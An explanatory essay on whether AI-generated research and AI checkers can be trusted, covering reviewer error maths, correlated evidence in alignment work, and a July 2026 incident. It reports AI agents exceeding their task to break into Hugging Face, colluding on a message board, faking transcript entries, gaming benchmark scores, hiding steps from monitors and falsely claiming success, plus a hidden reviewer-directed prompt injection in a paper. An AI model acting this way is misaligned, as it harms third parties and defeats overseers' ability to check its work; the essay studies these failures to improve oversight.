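Machine-learning research has fewer exact checks than mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues describe two case studies in which they gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

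Two cases are too few to estimate how often AI-written research is good enough, and people may judge other answers to their own question harshly. More importantly, the reviewers had already done the research, so they knew which experiments mattered and where the difficulties were. Such reviewers can reject work that looks finished but doesn't answer the question, but they are available only when people could have produced the work themselves.

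Reviewers who have not done the research often cannot find the flaws in a finished paper. Mo describes a study in which Luo and colleagues examined two open-source AI systems that write complete research papers. The systems sometimes chose favourable datasets, let test data leak into training, misused measures of success, or ran many experiments and reported the best result. These flaws were easy to overlook in the final papers, and Luo and colleagues needed the logs and code to detect them.

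Outsiders often lack those records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that the code was public for 83 per cent of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38 per cent. The code alone shows a reviewer what a system could have done, but not how many attempts it discarded before reporting a success.

### Why approval is weak evidence of truth

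A reviewer's approval is good evidence only if the reviewer would probably have rejected a wrong analysis. Let *p* be the share of analyses that are right, *a* the chance that a reviewer approves a right one, and *f* the chance that they approve a wrong one. The share of approved analyses that are right is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose that half of all analyses are right and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of those.

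- If they approve 1 per cent of the wrong ones, 99 per cent of the approved analyses are right.
- If they approve 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the figure is 75 per cent.
- If they approve 90 per cent of the wrong ones, it is 50 per cent, and the review has added nothing.

Repeated attempts increase the risk of approving a wrong answer. If each wrong answer has an independent 5 per cent chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 50 is approved is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. Training a model on human ratings is a similar search, because it strengthens whatever raters approve, including mistakes they failed to notice.

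In 2024, Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on people's ratings. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and about 18 points on programming problems. The judges had little time and the models were much weaker than those of 2026, so the effects may differ in size for newer models or less hurried judges.

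A related problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had helped weaken the training that kept flattery in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in small trials had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

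Ratings from an AI system, like ratings from people, can have this effect. Another AI system scored the plans of the model trained on simulated regulations, and the model learned to describe old loopholes in more compliant language.

An appeal that has nothing to do with the work can also win a reviewer's approval. Retraction Watch reports that a published biomechanics paper, since retracted by the publisher, contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers to give it a good review. The instruction was inside a graph, in tiny letters that matched the graph's colour. This trick was crude, but a better persuader could sway the reviewer with an argument that looks like ordinary good reasoning.

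AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more striking because giving money goes further than saying one agrees.

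Neither comparison shows that an AI system could persuade a security engineer to accept a false report about a log. The engineer has relevant knowledge and can check the evidence. But few people who depend on such a report have both the knowledge and the access, and an overworked engineer may not have time to check.

Persuasive AI can also lead people towards the truth. In an experiment published in Science in 2024, conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a particular conspiracy theory by an average of 20 per cent. The journal has since issued an expression of concern because the researchers found inconsistencies in their data, though they say a reanalysis supports the findings. In the formula, a more persuasive analyst raises both *a* and *f*. Reviewers then approve more analyses, both right and wrong, and their approval is weaker evidence of which ones are right.

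### Which claims depend on the method

How much an unforeseen method matters depends on what the AI system claims. This table lists claims roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Claim | What can settle it | Does it matter if nobody foresaw or understands the method? |
|---|---|---|
| These are the factors of this number | Multiplying them | No |
| This theorem is true | A proof checker, and people who read the formal statement | No, if the statement says what they meant |
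| This code works | Tests | Not for the inputs tested, but possibly for the others |
| This experiment shows that a training method works | Repeating it, with records of every attempt | Yes, because the method may have produced a misleading success |
| These logs contain nothing dangerous | A search that would have found any danger | Yes, because the search may have missed something or hidden it |
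| This plan will keep a future system safe | Carrying it out | Yes, because the harm may come before the evidence |

The attacks that Anthropic's researchers could run against a fresh key rank with the factorisation, well above the estimates of what a future quantum computer could do. A single safety study may contain a computer-checked proof, an experiment that others can repeat, and a conclusion about future models that goes well beyond both. The proof and the experiment can make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

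Even when a result is easy to check, the check does not show how the system got it. An agent might find the factors of a number by stealing them from someone's computer, and multiplying them would not reveal the theft. Likewise, checking the July agents' answers would not have shown whether they had broken into Hugging Face, so the people running the benchmark still needed to know what the agents had done.

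The employee with the clean report could partly check it by planting a few known attacks in copies of the logs and seeing how many the AI system finds. If the system misses half of them, the report is weak evidence that the logs are clean. If it finds them all, the employee has good evidence about attacks of those kinds, but much weaker evidence about kinds that nobody thought to plant.

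## How AI analysis goes wrong without intent to mislead

An AI system may search logs as honestly as it can, miss an attack, and report that the logs are clean. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that mistakes like this could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model, even if no AI system set out to deceive anyone. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The paper examines a leading proposal for making very capable AI safe, in which AI agents take over more and more of the alignment research.

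Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents research how to align the next model. They concentrate on cases where the research looks convincing but contains a serious error that nobody notices, so the developer is confident but wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents might sabotage the research because they are scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Or the research might not find a way to align the next model, in which case the developer would at least know that it had failed.

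Their definition of scheming does not count isolated cheating, such as gaming a test to get a better score, so an agent that is not scheming may still be dishonest now and then.

### The overall safety assessment

The research is supposed to produce what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate based on all the evidence of the probability that the next model is not scheming. It could be a formal document, a risk report or one person's judgement. To justify deployment, the assessment must show a low risk and be calibrated. If a developer's estimates are calibrated, about one in a hundred of the models it gives a 1 per cent chance of scheming will be scheming.

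Researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Instead, they test whether it is honest, probe its internal activity, and experiment on weaker models that they have deliberately given a fault. It is easy to misjudge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

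The other difficulty is combining many results into one estimate when the results depend on one another. The assessment can therefore be wrong because a single result is wrong, or because the results were combined incorrectly, even if each is correct within its scope.

Errors within single results can pass from people to agents and back. If researchers tend to overrate a certain kind of honesty test and train an agent on their ratings, the agent can learn to overrate the test too, and the same researchers may find nothing to object to when they review its work. This can happen in any fuzzy task that is hard to supervise, and work that looks well defined often includes such tasks. For example, an agent that searches a model for faults has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario, how to interpret what the model does and how to present the findings.

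### Five reasons the errors may be harder to catch

People make systematic mistakes in research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder for reviewers to catch.

One cause is selection, because training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the others, 28 errors remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The work is much better, but review now catches only 29 per cent of its errors, down from 80 per cent.

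In this example, the number of unnoticed errors stays at 20, so selection has not made the final result worse. The result would get worse if training also taught the agent to make wrong answers more convincing, as happened in the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues. Neither effect requires an unforeseen method, because the surviving errors may be of a kind that every reviewer knows about but often overlooks.

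Agents may also make mistakes that people would not. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test might see the name. This would be easy to fix once noticed, but a human researcher would be unlikely to do it, so a reviewer might not check for it. A subtler problem is that models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from small clues, so the model might recognize a test from its wording alone. These mistakes are unforeseen in that nobody has listed them, but most would be obvious or easy to explain afterwards. An agent can make them without being more capable than its reviewers, simply because it works differently.

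Some arguments may be impossible for people to follow. A method for aligning a superhuman system might rest on concepts that people lack, or on patterns an agent has learned from vast amounts of data and cannot put into words. For instance, an agent might predict that a training method will produce honest models because it resembles thousands of earlier successes, without being able to say how. Of the five reasons, only this one depends on methods that people could not recognise even when shown them. It is also the most speculative, since nobody has publicly documented such a method in alignment research.

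Large volumes of work are a problem even if each piece is simple. More research means more errors, and hurried reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research collected what companies have published about how much people still review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in every one to two million of all transcripts. AI systems narrow down the flagged transcripts before people see them, and also summarise, filter and analyse the findings of evaluations.

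A large body of research is also harder to combine. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a weakness, and a thousand papers form 499,500. Checking every pair would still not be enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help predict either of the others, but knowing any two determines the third.

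The last reason is that AI-written results are more likely to share the same errors. Agents may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods, so a thousand of them can all make the same mistake. If agents start designing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every result that uses it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI agents converged on similar methods. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train faults out of smaller models. Of the methods they proposed against sycophancy, in which a model gives up the truth to agree with a user, 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of the methods against power seeking, 95 per cent trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers.

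Similar methods are not necessarily wrong, and the agents sometimes switched when another approach worked better. They also shared a literature survey and could read one another's results. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant published work, so some of the similarity came from human researchers.

Errors can be correlated without any unforeseen method, but an unforeseen method can make the correlation much more damaging. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model manipulates its own training. If the next model learned to do this, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

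### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which agents have written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. That theory could be the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the number of papers here is illustrative.

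Start with a 30 per cent chance that the model is scheming, or odds of 3 to 7. Suppose that a paper is certain to be favourable if the model is not scheming and has a 50 per cent chance of being favourable if it is. Each favourable paper then halves the odds of scheming. If the ten papers are independent, the odds become

(3/7) × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.0004

The chance of scheming is now about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,400.

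Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is false in a way that makes all ten papers favourable whether or not the model is scheming. If the model is scheming, the chance of ten favourable papers is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (1/2)^10 ≈ 0.201

If it is not scheming, ten favourable papers are still certain. The chance of scheming, given ten favourable papers, is therefore

(0.3 × 0.201) / (0.3 × 0.201 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.08

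That is about 8 per cent, roughly 190 times the estimate for independent papers. Every experiment may have been done carefully and reported accurately. The error is treating ten papers as ten separate pieces of evidence.

| Favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming with a 20% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 8.8% |
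| 10 | 0.04% | 7.9% |
| 20 | 0.00004% | 7.9% |

After the first few papers, more research of the same kind makes almost no difference. Testing the shared theory would help far more. If researchers cut the chance that the theory is false from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the chance of scheming, given the original ten papers, would be about 0.9 per cent.

An unbroken run of favourable papers can be a sign that the analysis is flawed. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model is scheming and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every paper favourable. Without the flaw, each paper has an 80 per cent chance of being favourable if the model is not scheming and a 40 per cent chance if it is. Even a model that is not scheming would then get ten favourable papers in a row only about 11 per cent of the time. Ten in a row would therefore raise the chance that the flaw exists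 from 20 to 77 per cent, but lower the chance of scheming only from 30 to 23 per cent.

Banks made this kind of mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from a period when house prices were rising. When prices fell, loans that had looked largely independent defaulted at the same time.

Standard alignment tests in 2026 shared an assumption about which behaviours mattered, and AI agents did things outside it in the July attack. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduced behaviours from the attack, found that the tests did not measure most of them. The AI safety community had not flagged them as especially concerning either. A model could therefore have passed every standard test and still been disposed to behave as the July agents did.

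The 20 per cent is the hard part of the calculation. Some shared weaknesses are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique to read a model's internal activity. Others are unknown, and somebody has to guess how likely they are. Safety engineers have proposed drawing the dependencies between claims as a network of probabilities, but a network can include only the dependencies that somebody has thought of. A developer could instead have an agent pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

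### Why repetition may not correct the errors

Scientists have often shared a mistaken belief and later corrected it. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. No individual needed perfect judgement, because later work exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology.

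They argue that alignment research lacks the safe feedback needed for such correction. If an assessment is too optimistic, a developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, and there may be no chance to try again.

Charlie Griffin explains the problem in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a paper he contributed to, as a trade-off between how safe feedback is and how directly it measures what people want to know. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about patients, while testing it on patients is informative but one may die. Researchers who want an AI system to make money can move gradually from safer to more direct feedback, rewarding it first for profits in a simulated trading account, then in a real account, and finally for raising the value of a whole company. The risk grows at each stage, but a failure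 is usually survivable.

Researchers cannot safely test an alignment method by releasing a superintelligence and adjusting the method if it fails, because the failure would be catastrophic. They can use safer measures, such as whether research looks good to human reviewers, but selecting on those measures makes them unreliable. Griffin concludes that alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if the alignment problem is solvable in principle.

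Developers do get some feedback. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and investigators learned a good deal from the Hugging Face attack. These failures were recoverable, and developers can use them to correct their methods. Griffin says much depends on whether lessons from today's models carry over to superhuman ones, and on how gradually models improve. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its mistakes are more likely to be small enough to learn from.

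### How strong the replies are

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains systematic errors, and that people also find it hard to combine correlated evidence. They claim only that AI-generated research could end up with more errors after review than equivalent human research, and they support this with reasons rather than measurements.

Researchers could in principle measure how often reviewers miss such errors. In *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blogger proposes giving AI safety researchers faulty work without telling them about the faults, and counting how many they find. The blogger now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might. A fair test would also include faulty work by people, to show whether AI errors are harder to catch.

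Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about a large part of the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he observes that much empirical work on alignment looks like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He thinks some other alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate. His distinction suggests that trust should depend on the kind of work. People may need to be no more suspicious of an AI agent's experiment on a small model than of a colleague's, but much more suspicious of the agent's judgement about what the experiment implies for a superhuman model.

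Another reply is that current errors are often easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues agree, because today's models frequently state their intentions in their chains of thought or deceive people in obvious ways. They also cite developers' findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers could measure these rates because the tasks had no honest solution, so any claim of success had to be false. The figures show that models make false claims often enough to matter, but they don't measure how often people would notice such claims on tasks where success was possible.

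Developers who know that some AI-written research is bad, but not which parts, could also trust all of it less. They may treat a million AI-written papers as equivalent to a few thousand human ones. The main harm would then be slow progress, not false confidence. Reducing each paper's weight by a fixed proportion is a reasonable defence against scattered errors, but it does not solve the problem of a shared flaw. In the worked example, suppose the developer halves the weight of each paper, so that it takes two papers to halve the odds of scheming. Ten papers then give an estimate of 1.3 per cent, still well below 8 per cent, and another ten bring it back to 0.04 per cent. The developer would have to limit how much the whole group of papers could change the estimate, however many papers there were.

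The most substantial reply is that AI can also replicate and challenge results on a scale that people cannot match. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, provide the best evidence. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks can already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They used benchmark results rather than human approval to judge whether a method worked.

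1. Five agents work on one fault at the same time, sharing their results, for up to 48 hours.
2. Each agent proposes a method and describes it in a short paper, which the system freezes before anyone sees a result. An AI monitor checks that the code matches the paper and breaks no rules.
3. The agent trains the smaller model for about half an hour, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks. Each score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closes. Raising a benchmark from 60 to 80 per cent, for example, closes half the gap.
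4. The program combines the scores with a geometric mean, so a method gets nothing overall if it fails to improve any one of the benchmarks. It also rejects methods that significantly damage the model's general abilities.
5. The researchers test the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents have never seen. They then apply the method that does best there to larger models and put it through a separate automated audit.

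The top method beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark for all ten faults. The selected methods also did better in almost all of the audits, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

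These safeguards address several of the paper's five reasons. A hidden benchmark makes it harder for an agent to succeed just by pleasing its judge, and the frozen papers stop it from changing its explanation to fit the result. Even so, another check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Ten copied the format of a benchmark, and eight tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor. Some attempts did more than one of these things. None of them produced a method that the researchers reported. Chen and colleagues say the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might have got further.

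Claude Sonnet 5 also spent about 60 hours creating training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent in the automated audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version's score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it covers only the same ten faults and does not show that the model was aligned overall.

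Chen and colleagues do not claim to refute the paper by Bowkis and colleagues. They cite it to explain why they chose tasks that benchmarks can judge, and they warn that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also say the approach could fail on unknown and rare faults, because agents have nothing to optimise against without a benchmark.

Using AI to look for flaws in results helps only if the AI is good at finding them. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports weaknesses in the tools that might relieve overworked scientific reviewers. Even good tools have to be told what to look for. The researchers who reproduced the Hugging Face behaviours say they succeeded only because they already knew what they were looking for, and that the work took a lot of labour. They later developed auditing agents that take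 a description of a behaviour and try to provoke it in a model. Such agents could take over much of the labour, but somebody still has to supply the description.

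## Whether one AI system can check another

An auditing agent is itself an AI system, so somebody has to decide whether to trust its report. An agent weaker than the system it examines may not recognise what that system is doing, and if the agent is equally strong, people have the same reasons to doubt it as they had to doubt the first system. Neither problem completely rules out using one AI system to check another.

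### Weaker checkers and equal ones

A weaker checker is sure to fail only against grade 3 methods, which it would not recognise even when shown them. It only has to notice a grade 1 method to catch it. A model that could never have planned the attack on Hugging Face can still understand a passage in which an agent says it is using a stolen password. Grade 2 methods are harder because the checker needs an explanation, which may have to come from the system it is checking. It can test each step of that explanation or use a debate in which a rival system challenges it.

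Calling one system "weaker" also treats ability as a single quantity. A checker might be much worse than the analyst at hacking but still have the complete logs, more time, and the ability to rerun the analyst under different conditions. Similarly, financial auditors can catch fraud by executives even though they could not do the executives' jobs.

The other half of the dilemma is that an equally strong checker might make the same mistakes as the analyst, or might mislead people on purpose. A second copy of the analyst is the worst choice on both counts, but even a copy is of some use. The model that learned to exploit simulated regulations flagged just under 40 per cent of its own loopholes as exploitative. A system with different training may have different weaknesses, so it matters how much today's models differ.

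### How alike the mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so a plain count of agreements would make them look too similar. The researchers therefore compared the observed agreement with what they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

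κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a score of 1 means they always agree. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option in a multiple-choice question, but it is easier to understand with models that just pick one option.

Suppose that two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of five-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64 per cent of the questions and both would pick the same wrong answer on 1 per cent, so chance agreement is 65 per cent. Now suppose that both are right on 72 per cent and pick the same wrong answer on 7 per cent. They agree on 79 per cent, and κ is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. When the first model is wrong, the second gives the same wrong answer 35 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if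 their errors were independent. Someone using the second model to check the first would therefore see no disagreement on about a third of the first model's errors.

To see how similarity affects judging, Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers calculated similarity from the multiple-choice answers, and the judges marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

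AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was justified, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

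Choosing a judge from another company would not fully solve the problem, because judges also favoured similar models from other families. A judge without an answer key will tend to accept an answer it would have given itself.

The bias was weaker in the four largest judges (0.35 to 0.45) than in the five smaller ones (0.60 to 0.65). But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A stronger judge may therefore score answers with less bias and still miss more errors, because it shares them with the model it is judging.

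Differences between models also helped in training. Across 12 pairs of models, a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. A weak checker can therefore be worth adding to a strong one if the two make different mistakes.

These models were far less capable than those of 2026, and exam questions are very different from a log full of half-hidden misconduct, so the numbers probably don't apply here. The underlying risk remains, because someone who asks an AI system to read such a log has no answer key either.

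### What happened in July 2026

AI systems and people had several chances to catch misconduct in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

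The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved by the permitted route. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, came across one another, and began to cooperate. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

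No agent alerted a person, although many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and some had questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling anyone. Those agents reasoned that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it, and none looked for a way. Some agents raised their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

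The agents occasionally restrained themselves or one another. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to private data, but dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent soon joined in.

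People should therefore not count on agents to report their peers unasked, especially when the agents share a goal. OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. The episode is much weaker evidence about AI systems assigned to check others. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack without telling anyone, but when the investigators had the same model analyze the logs, it found much of the evidence against the agents.

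### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's ordinary security monitoring raised alarms well before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, events ran as follows.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
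- Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. Responders found that agents had taken control of the software cache they were using to communicate. OpenAI took it offline, added restrictions, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
- On 16 July, three days after shutting the intruders out, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data.
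- On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says its incident-response leaders had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A more capable checker would have added little on 27 June, because the tool had worked and the responders understood roughly what the agents were doing but misjudged how much it mattered.

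OpenAI also says that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, and Wijk and colleagues think the usual filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, OpenAI reached this conclusion after it knew what had happened, and the evaluation ran without those filters.

### How AI systems read the logs

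OpenAI ran its own investigation with outside help, including from the security firm CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research ran another jointly. The two reports came out on the same day but are not independent, because OpenAI drew on the joint team's findings and supplied the team's data. OpenAI also set which dates and questions the team could cover, could remove non-public information, and allowed the team to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

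A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong post of the report, still objects that these terms were too restrictive and wants the kind of access that American transport-accident investigators have. This investigation had six days on site. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

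With little time available, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on their GPT-5.6 Sol analysis agents. The model's safeguards against hacking initially interfered with the analysis, so OpenAI provided a version without them.

1. For each of twelve behaviours, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them, Sol read through every transcript in sections and listed the relevant passages, with a score from 1 to 5 for importance.
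2. Another agent read the top-scoring passages and a random sample of the others, then wrote up its conclusions.
3. The investigators read the write-ups and checked selected passages themselves. For three of the twelve searches, they did not have time to read much of the analysis.

The analysis agents made some basic mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, which nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the investigators worry that its summaries were too charitable. This kind of bias is to be expected when a checker resembles the system it checks, although nobody tested whether a less similar model would have done better.

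More seriously, the first search for deception missed actions that some agents had faked in their transcripts. A later search specifically for tampering found clear evidence of it in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, but missed a case involving the agent that had started the message board. All the tampering that the investigators know of consisted of small, obvious tests, but they cannot rule out subtler cases.

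The results also depended heavily on how a search was worded. At least 20 per cent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts by one narrow definition. The figure rose to about 50 per cent with looser definitions that included some other ways of fooling the scorer.

The investigators had little protection against deliberate deception by the AI checkers. Greenblatt writes that they had no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI systems helping them. Even so, Wijk and colleagues worried that reading about agents colluding might make Sol more inclined to collude.

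The investigators could check the AI's work more reliably where they had known answers to compare it with. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, but agents sometimes saw the time while they worked. The analysis agents found these times and estimated the ones in between. To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one, about 139,000 in all, and compared each with its estimate. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where the times were easy to estimate.

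The investigators also tested whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant transcripts. They had an analysis agent search the first set of about 285 for whoever had written 15 messages about Hugging Face, and it could find the writers of only 3. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found 6. The agent had missed half of the writers it could have found, but it was still right that most of the activity was missing from the data. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. In that set, an analysis agent traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and the investigators believe that agents in the set were responsible for another six.

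### When the checker reads written reasoning

Most of what is known about the July agents' motives comes from their chains of thought. Agents wrote openly about cheating and doing things the user had not authorised. They went to great lengths to disguise their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though a checker with the full transcript could read both. A search found no evidence of attempts to manipulate the reasoning.

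The investigators are not sure why. They raise the possibility that the agents had learned to write their reasoning without regard to whether checkers would read it, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If a developer rewarded or punished models for what they wrote there, the models might learn to leave out the incriminating parts.

Written reasoning can also become too compressed or peculiar to follow, even when the model isn't hiding anything. This would most weaken reports that nothing is wrong, because finding no plain statement of intent is weak evidence when the reasoning is hard to read. Suppose a monitor flags 2 per cent of one model's transcripts and 1 per cent of its successor's. The successor may behave better, or its reasoning may be harder for the monitor to interpret. The developer would need other evidence, such as the models' actions, to tell which.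 OpenAI's plan for preventing another such incident relies partly on more monitoring of chains of thought, so it is vulnerable to this problem.

Some of the July reasoning was already hard for people to interpret, and Wijk and colleagues had to mark phrases whose meaning they were unsure of. The agents often seemed to understand one another's terse messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. Similarity may therefore make a model better at interpreting another model's reasoning but also more lenient in judging it. A developer could ask a similar model to explain the reasoning and a dissimilar one to judge it, but the judge would then depend on the explanation.

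### Why checkers may keep up

People who are hopeful about AI checkers can argue from the same premise that if greater ability brings methods nobody had listed, some of them should be methods of detection. One modest example is estimating when events happened from the moments when agents saw a clock, a method the analysis agents helped devise. The chess argument also applies here, because an analyst less capable than its checker cannot predict everything the checker will look for.

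This does not guarantee that the analyst and its checkers will stay evenly matched. An analyst can escape detection with a single method that every checker misses, but one mistake among thousands of logged actions can expose it. Keeping full logs and limiting what agents can change in them favours the checkers.

Developers can also use several checkers with different training. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks will get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of the attacks that the first one missed, 6 per cent will get past both, and the second checker adds much less than its own miss rate suggests. Developers can measure this overlap on attacks they already know about and choose checkers that miss different ones. The measurement by Goel and colleagues is a reason to do so, since models from different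 companies don't necessarily make different errors.

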